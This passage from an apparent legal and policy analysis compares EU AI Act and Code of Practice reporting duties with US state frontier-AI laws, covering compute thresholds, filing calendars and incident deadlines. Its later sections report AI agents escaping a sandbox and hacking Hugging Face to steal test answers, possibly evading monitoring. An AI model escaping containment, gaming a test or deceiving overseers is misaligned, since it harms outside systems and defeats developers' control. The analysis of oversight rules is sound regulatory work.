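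Reporting near misses, where a serious incident almost happened, changed from a commitment to something "encouraged". The first draft was inconsistent, because its main measure covered only serious incidents but a sub-measure added near misses. The chairs chose the narrower text, which matches the wording of the Act.

The fight over external evaluation was harder. The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Some participants then demanded stricter rules, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Under the second draft, a company can go without outside assessors for a given risk if it has the expertise to assess the risk itself and can show that its model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market. A company that looks for a qualified assessor in good faith and finds none can do the work internally and explain why. It can also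 disagree with the assessors' conclusions, as long as it records the disagreement in its report.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes outside assessment the rule again, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that the detailed measure let companies avoid assessment because of their internal expertise or because a similar model was safe. The second draft had required both conditions. If WITNESS describes the measure correctly, the third draft made it easier for companies to be excused, even though its general rule sounds stricter.

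The third draft dropped the performance indicators, which were measurable signs that a company was keeping a commitment. The second draft had included sample indicators, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, or publishing a Model Report within five days of release. The chairs turned a few of the copyright indicators into measures and told participants not to expect any indicators in the final Code, saying that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. As the chairs had noted, badly chosen indicators can encourage companies to meet the number and neglect the purpose. But without indicators, it is harder for the AI Office to prove that a company has broken a commitment.

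Successive drafts also required providers to publish less. Under the first draft, providers would have published their frameworks and safety reports with sensitive passages removed. After they complained about the burden, the second draft allowed them to publish a model card or similar document instead of the full report. The third draft required them to publish information only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

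Civil society organisations objected most strongly to the treatment of fundamental rights. In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they protested that the third draft had moved risks to these rights, and risks of child sexual abuse material, into an appendix of voluntary measures. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters answered that companies building products on a model should be responsible for how those products affect people's rights. Gilbert + Tobin describe the final Code as an attempt at compromise, with fundamental rights still missing from the list of risks that every developer must assess.

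The chairs also made useful additions to the drafts. In the second, they explained who counts as a qualified assessor, asked companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and listed what an incident report should contain. In the third, they introduced a single documentation form and a specific security goal of protecting unreleased models against well-resourced non-state attackers.

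Both legislators and industry criticised the result. IAPP reports that five members of Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency measures and weaker rules on risk assessment. They complained that Parliament had not been consulted on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. One of the five, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, welcomed the improvements on fundamental rights and copyright but said that providers had "obtained important concessions". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, said the text was overly prescriptive and went beyond the scope of the Act.

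The documented changes from the first draft to the second on the timing of reports, external testing and publication all went in the direction providers wanted. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the chairs found the right balance.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other fourteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI was still listed as a signatory to the safety chapter only.

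In April 2026, the European Commission's list had 28 companies besides xAI. Eight of them are no longer on it, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta has been added. The Commission gives no reason, but none of the eight was a frontier developer, so the change makes little difference to what the AI Office learns about the most capable models. The absence of Meta and of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba matters more.

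Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) notes. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI accepted the part on safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the Code, although it had similar worries about copyright and trade secrets and warned that the Code could slow down AI in Europe.

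The Commission had made refusing to sign unattractive. It focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and it promised to treat those that needed time to implement it fully as acting in good faith. According to the European Commission (2025), companies that don't sign must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The suggested gap analysis supports Mätzler's impression that the AI Office judges all companies against the Code, whether or not they signed it.

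Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, and an updated version applies to them only if they sign it. The Commission will therefore need their consent whenever it wants to ask more of them. Between updates, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office discusses how to apply the Code.

### Harmonised standards

The AI Act also provides for harmonised standards. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees. They write the standard, but following it creates a presumption of compliance only once the EU cites it in the Official Journal. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out that the Act, as a product safety law, relies heavily on such standards.

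CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021 and accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025). Over 1,000 experts contribute to the committee across five working groups, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still described its standards as under development in April 2026. One of the main drafts, which covers quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). The Commission had revised the original deadline by then, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

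Most of this work concerns high-risk systems, whose rules the EU postponed in July 2026. For general-purpose models, the first draft described the Code as a bridge until harmonised standards exist. The chairs changed this in the second draft to say that the Code "may serve" as a bridge. A company that wants certainty about its reports to the AI Office will probably have to rely on the Code for some time.

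### How much detail belongs in the law

The Act contains some precise rules, such as the threshold of 10^25 operations and the two-week limit for notifying the Commission. It also contains broad principles, such as the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and somebody has to decide how many days that allows.

A precise rule in the law applies equally to Meta and Google, and a company can't avoid it by declining to sign. Elected politicians have voted on it, and officials can enforce it without first arguing about its meaning. But the law can be out of date before it takes effect. The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal around the uses of AI, and by June 2023 both Parliament and the Council had concluded that it lacked rules for the most important models. The legislators partly solved this problem for the threshold by letting the Commission amend it without a new law.

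Codes and standards are supposed to be quicker to write and revise than laws. The Code took about nine months to draft, while the Act took over three years, and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years. The standards have so far been no faster than the law. Experts can also write more useful instructions than legislators on matters such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The Code's chairs wanted measures specific enough for companies to know what to do, yet flexible enough to still apply to the next generation of models. One of their solutions was to refer to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases.

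The history of the Code suggests leaving testing methods to a code, because they change quickly, and setting the basic terms of reporting in law. The due date of a report, the events it must cover and the office that receives it don't depend on the state of the technology, and companies have an obvious interest in bargaining over them. The AI Act left the due date of the Model Report to the Code, and the providers got it moved to the day of release within five weeks of the first draft. A legislator who wants reports before release should put that requirement in the law.

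## Deciding who must report and what they file before release

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act set only one filing deadline in days or weeks, the two weeks for notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for later filings, so they apply only to companies that signed it. Meta and Google must both notify the Commission on the same terms, but Meta didn't sign the Code and, unlike Google, doesn't have to meet its deadlines.

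### The compute threshold

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model for these before it exists, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a chip performs).

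Providers calculate this number themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The simpler method works for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

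The other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to reach 10^25.

The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate within 30%. This margin can affect whether a provider reports a model near the threshold. The developer of the model above, for example, could estimate 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith and conclude that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

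The total should include all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to a smaller one through distillation. The last exclusion is generous, because a distilled model can be much more capable than other models trained with a similar amount of computation.

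Whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on a far lower compute figure, 10^23. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its developer used.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Developers reserve computing power before they start a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate beforehand the total they will use. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep monitoring the total, because any further training by the same company counts towards it, even after release.

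The notification can be very short. It gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before its release without learning what the model can do.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards because, in the Commission's view, a well-protected model still has risks to manage. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify again if the facts change substantially.

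This rebuttal is useful for a model that took a lot of compute but turned out to be mediocre, but less so for one that has aged, because under Article 52 providers can make these arguments only with the notification. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but the Article gives no matching right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold.

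The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic-risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but didn't. In that case, the duties date back to the moment the model met the test, and the provider may face a fine.

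The regime's weak point is detecting efficient models. According to the guidelines, developers currently have to notify the Commission only when they pass the compute threshold or make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer reaches the frontier with less compute, the Commission has to discover the model itself.

### Companies that modify another company's model

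Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that is 4 × 10^24 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

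A company that crosses this line with a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on the heavier duties. Its technical documentation only has to describe the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, so an ordinary modification would have to grow more than thirtyfold to reach the Commission's one-third threshold. This high threshold spares thousands of small businesses from filing reports about models they barely changed. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because removing the safety training from an openly released model takes very little. The Commission describes the one-third rule as "indicative", and its underlying test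 is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could depart from the rule in a serious case, although a small company would have little warning.

### The thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A developer with a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the compute and revenue thresholds as alike in all three laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York has a further condition, that compute costs exceed $100 million. It is unclear from the two law firms'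 accounts whether that condition still applies.

The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 is larger in practice than it may sound. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives training figures for four well-known models. DeepSeek and Meta reported their own figures, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
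|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |

If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, falls short of the American threshold of 10^26. That wouldn't exempt OpenAI if it has trained a larger model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

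DeepSeek-V3 falls below both thresholds, so under EU law the Commission would have to classify it as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative. The state laws, as the law firms describe them, have no comparable way to cover a model below 10^26.

Under the revenue test, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product could train a model above 10^26 and still have only the lighter duties. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a developer can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models, so a small company that crosses 10^25 files the same kinds of report as Google, though the Code lets small and medium-sized companies include less detail in their Model Reports.

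A developer's location has little effect on whether state laws cover it. Crowell & Moring point out that each law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world.

### What a training-compute test misses

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute means a more capable model. This was reasonable when legislators chose the numbers, but it has become weaker.

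Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of capable models each year. It will also catch more models that are nowhere near the frontier, because training budgets keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

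The other reason is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A model that works through a problem at length, or produces many answers and picks the best, can solve harder problems without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference. It also lists four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

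*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Such a measure would be hard to use as a legal trigger because inference compute depends on the customer and the question, and a provider can increase it long after release. Training compute is a single total that a developer can estimate in advance, though the paper warns that companies do not necessarily track even this exactly.

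Inference compute is better suited to setting duties for models already covered by the rules than to deciding which models are covered, and the Code already uses it this way. Companies can set an amount of inference compute at which they will test a model again, and an increase that materially changes a model's capabilities can require a new version of its Model Report. The EU's regime therefore accounts for inference more than its threshold suggests, but only for models that have already crossed that threshold.

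The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission's priorities in February 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, but it had postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update that April, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

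Raising the threshold without updating the other criteria would be a mistake. At 10^26, it would no longer cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B or GPT-5, and the Commission would have to designate models of that size itself. A higher threshold is easier to defend if the Commission can also identify capable models by their test results. Until then, a low threshold with a working rebuttal process is safer, because an unnecessary notification requires little more than a calculation and a letter. The duties that follow are much more expensive, so the provider of a weak model needs a quick decision on its rebuttal.

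### Technical documentation

A provider draws up technical documentation for each model it puts on the market, keeps it up to date for as long as the model is in use, and hands it over on request rather than by a set filing date. The Code's transparency chapter includes a standard Model Documentation Form for this purpose.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand the documentation through a request for information under Article 91, and that the request must state its purpose and set a deadline. This arrangement saves officials from receiving hundreds of documents they have no time to read, but they may learn nothing from a model's documentation before its release unless they already have a reason to ask for it.

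### The Safety and Security Framework

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies what a Framework must contain. A company divides each risk into tiers, explains which level it considers acceptable and why, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. This forecast may be the most useful part for a regulator, because it warns of capabilities that nobody has built yet.

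The company must also explain in its Framework who in the company is responsible for which risks, when it will run quick tests during development, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission or two weeks before the model goes on the market, whichever is earlier. It must then give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days. The same deadline applies to updates, which must come with a list of changes and the reasons for them.

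Signatories have to assess the Framework at least every twelve months after release, and sooner if they have reason to think that it no longer works or that they aren't following it. The assessment covers any times the company broke its own rules. The measure on notifications mentions the Framework and its updates but not the assessment, so AI Office officials who want to know whether a company followed its rules may have to ask for it.

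### The Model Report

The Model Report covers a particular model and contains much more evidence. In its central part, the company explains in detail why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and states the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The company also explains how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The supporting material includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Requiring samples is sensible because a score alone doesn't show whether a model failed a test or misunderstood the instructions. The company must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. It describes its protections against misuse and theft, and supplies any reports by independent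 evaluators or explains why it used none.

In its filing, a provider must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. It must also tell the AI Office about developments that change the wider risks, for example if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The company must still send an interim version without delay, containing its justification for proceeding and the information on wider risks. The evaluation results can come with the full report, so the AI Office may receive the company's conclusion up to three weeks before most of the evidence for it.

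A company must revise the report when something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a large change in how people use the model. If the company itself causes the change, for instance by adding new tools, it must finish the revision before customers get the new version. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will come out in less than a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk. The AI Office gets access to each update within five business days.

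### A calendar for one model

Suppose a company with no existing Framework plans the model from the earlier calculation, with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It has signed the Code and wants to release the model in the EU on 1 September 2027. If it uses all the time available at each step, its calendar looks like this.

| Date | Latest time for each step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
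| 1 February 2027 | The company estimates 1.2 × 10^25 operations and knows the model will cross the threshold | The two weeks begin |
| 15 February 2027 | It notifies the Commission | Act: two weeks |
| 15 March 2027 | It confirms its Framework | Code: four weeks after notification |
| 22 March 2027 | The AI Office gets the Framework | Code: five business days |
| 1 September 2027 | It releases the model, and the AI Office gets the Model Report | Code: by release |
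| 22 September 2027 | It supplies the full Model Report if it sent only an interim one | Code: 15 business days |
| 1 March 2028 | It updates the Model Report, unless an exception applies | Code: six months |
| 1 September 2028 | It completes its first yearly assessment of the Framework | Code: twelve months after release |

The requirement to confirm the Framework two weeks before release, by 18 August, makes no difference here because the four-week limit expired in March. It matters when a company discovers late that a model will cross the threshold. If extra training pushes the total over 10^25 and the company only realises this on 2 August, it has until 16 August to notify. The four-week limit would then fall on 13 September, so the 18 August deadline applies instead. The AI Office might not see the Framework until 25 August, a week before release.

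Ordinarily, the AI Office gets a compute figure in February and a general description of the company's procedures in March. Neither the Act nor these parts of the Code require the company to send its test results before September. An established developer would send even less, since it already has a Framework and may not need to change it for each new model. Officials could ask questions in the spring and summer, but the schedule doesn't require the company to send anything new unprompted.

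### Confidential filing or publication

The AI Office receives the full Framework without redactions. It also receives the Model Report unredacted, unless a national security law requires redactions. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect trade secrets and other sensitive information that officials obtain under the provision on systemic-risk models.

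California relies more on publication. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website that gives its frontier model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They must update their published framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). Illinois has largely followed this approach, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers there must also register with state regulators.

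Publishing a full Model Report would be a bad idea because its security section would help thieves and its development plans would be useful to competitors.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker when applied to the reasons a company gives for releasing a model. Outside researchers can often judge whether those reasons make sense without seeing every test result, and they may know things the AI Office doesn't. Publication also gives a company an incentive to be consistent, because the AI Office can compare what the company tells the public in California with what it files confidentially in Brussels and ask about any differences.

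It would therefore be best to require both a complete confidential report and a short public version covering the same model. Current European and American law together don't quite achieve this. If a model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a provider that has signed the Code must report it to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish a report in California. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 is in this range.

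### Reports at release or at regular intervals

Linking a report to a release has practical advantages. Officials can easily tell when the report is due, and the company has just tested the model and decided that the risks are acceptable. But a company controls its own release dates, and it may never report a model that it does not release.

The Commission has narrowed this gap somewhat. Its guidelines treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that decides which customers may open an account would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether a model that helps engineers build its successor would. The successor will become a product, but the Commission gives no such example, and a developer could argue that the work is research.

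The AI Office also learns something about unreleased models indirectly. A company's Framework must take account of the models it is developing or using as well as those it sells, and a Model Report covers plans for the next six months. But these descriptions are fairly general, and the company doesn't have to supply test results for a model that exists only in-house.

California's duties depend less on a release. The law covers developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes this reporting as regular. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes risks from a developer's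 own development, storage and use of a model, so the state can receive reports about a dangerous model that no customer has used.

Periodic reports have their own weaknesses. Companies tend to copy the previous text when little has changed, and a developer could train a model and use it widely among its staff between two reporting dates. Periodic reports also can't replace a report at release, when a new model becomes available to millions of people at once. But models used only inside a company have no release to link a report to, so regular reporting is the most dependable way to cover them.

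The Code's six-month update would be a good starting point. It currently covers the most capable models a company has on the market, and the same form would work for the most capable model the company uses in-house. Signatories could agree to this extension voluntarily, but a binding duty would probably require amending the Act, because it excludes research and development on models that have not yet reached the market.

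## Deciding which incidents must be reported, and how fast

The AI Act's exclusion of research and testing also affects which incidents must be reported. In 2026, agents from several developers got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the developers had to report this to a regulator.

### The duty in the AI Act

Providers of systemic-risk models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm to life and health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, even if an event leads to that harm only indirectly, according to the compliance website Agent Liability EU.

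The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. A death still counts even if a customer's mistake came between the model's output and the harm. The category for fundamental rights is also broad, since the breach doesn't have to be serious. But in every category the harm must already have happened. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and an engineer stops it in time, the provider probably has nothing to report under this definition.

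### The Code's deadlines

In Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues turned "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
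| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it, so the company can't wait for proof. The deadlines seem to depend more on how urgent an incident is than on how severe it is. In the first days of an attack on a power grid, authorities may still be able to limit the damage, while connecting a death to a model can take longer.

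In the initial report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available material on the model's role. It also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. It notes anything it doesn't yet know.

Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must include a root cause analysis. This covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also reports patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

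An incident counts as resolved once the company has acted to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. A company that is slow to fix the problem can therefore postpone its final report, but it must still send updates every four weeks.

Companies must also look for incidents by checking sources such as police reports, the news and social media, and by telling customers and other outsiders how to report problems. They keep the documentation for at least five years.

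The rule that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing" appears in a recital, one of the introductory statements in the Code's safety chapter, rather than in Commitment 9. According to act legal, the Commission has made the same point about its own reporting template. This removes one reason to stay silent, but nothing in the recital stops the Commission from using a report in an investigation.

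### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, had carried out the attack.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that its products use to block high-risk cyber activity, and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

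The Commission was briefed on the attack before the public learned of it, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI first learned of its agents' role on or after 16 July, the briefing met the Code's five-day deadline. It is less clear whether the briefing contained everything required in an initial report, and the AI Office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

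### Whether the AI Act required a report

Most of the harms in the Act's definition don't fit this attack. Published accounts mention no death or injury. Hugging Face is an important platform for developers, but the attack didn't cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of fundamental rights duties is possible if the agents reached personal data, although Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data. The remaining category is harm to property, which would have to be serious, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm to Hugging Face as limited.

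The Code is much easier to apply, because Commitment 9 sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches "including... cyberattacks", which describes this case well. But the Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, as Fischer and Presta note, but its guidance isn't binding.

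In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article when they suggest nearly the opposite, that the definition arguably wouldn't cover the attack.

The view that OpenAI had to report is the stronger one. The company signed a Code that sets a reporting deadline for this kind of event, and the Commission also reads the Act as requiring a report. The warning about future incidents is also justified. Suppose an agent run by a company that hasn't signed the Code steals some files but leaves the victim's systems working. The company could argue that none of the Act's harms had occurred, and the Commission could respond only with non-binding guidance.

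### The exemption for research and testing

The Act's exemption for research, testing and development lets a company experiment with a prototype without meeting all the duties that apply to a finished product. The exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, but it is unclear how that exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a closed test, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Developers normally plan real-world tests, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

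Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards against a provider that loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Both positions appear in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

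The Commission also told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers' duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until the model is retired. It told MLex that internal use, including the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

These explanations don't fit together very well. If the duties apply throughout training, it shouldn't matter whether a test counts as placing the model on the market. It also isn't obvious that a test of hacking ability would count under the Commission's own guidelines, under which internal use counts only if it is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty".

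Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, says the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. It would be strange if a company had fewer duties because its model was too dangerous to release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out in Soares's article that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". A company whose unreleased model escapes therefore has a serious legal argument that the Act doesn't apply. In October, while the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such hacks, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treated the question as open.

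OpenAI has a weaker argument than most. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of its two models as unreleased, though MLex refers to "unreleased models". OpenAI also signed the Code, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Under the Code, that lifecycle expressly includes development before a model goes on the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so legislators should amend the exemption to end when a model affects systems outside the developer's control.

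### Whether the American state laws required a report

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Arnold and Llerena say all three laws define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of both thresholds.

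The fourth category doesn't require harm, but several conditions must all be met. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done this, because they bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. The agents could also have been using every means available to solve the task, and public reports don't establish whether they tried to hide what they did.

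The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and arguably it did. The attack took place during an evaluation of cyber skills on a set task, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have designed to provoke an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties the laws address. They conclude that the laws arguably didn't require a report.

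California's authorities said that the July attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The laws in New York and Illinois couldn't have applied because they don't take effect until the beginning of 2027.

| Rule | Time for the first report | Did it require a report on Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Without undue delay | Disputed |
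| Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Yes, within five days |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | No, not yet in force |

Officials wouldn't have learned much from a state report anyway. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. OpenAI's voluntary account was far more detailed.

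### DseWiki and RubyGems

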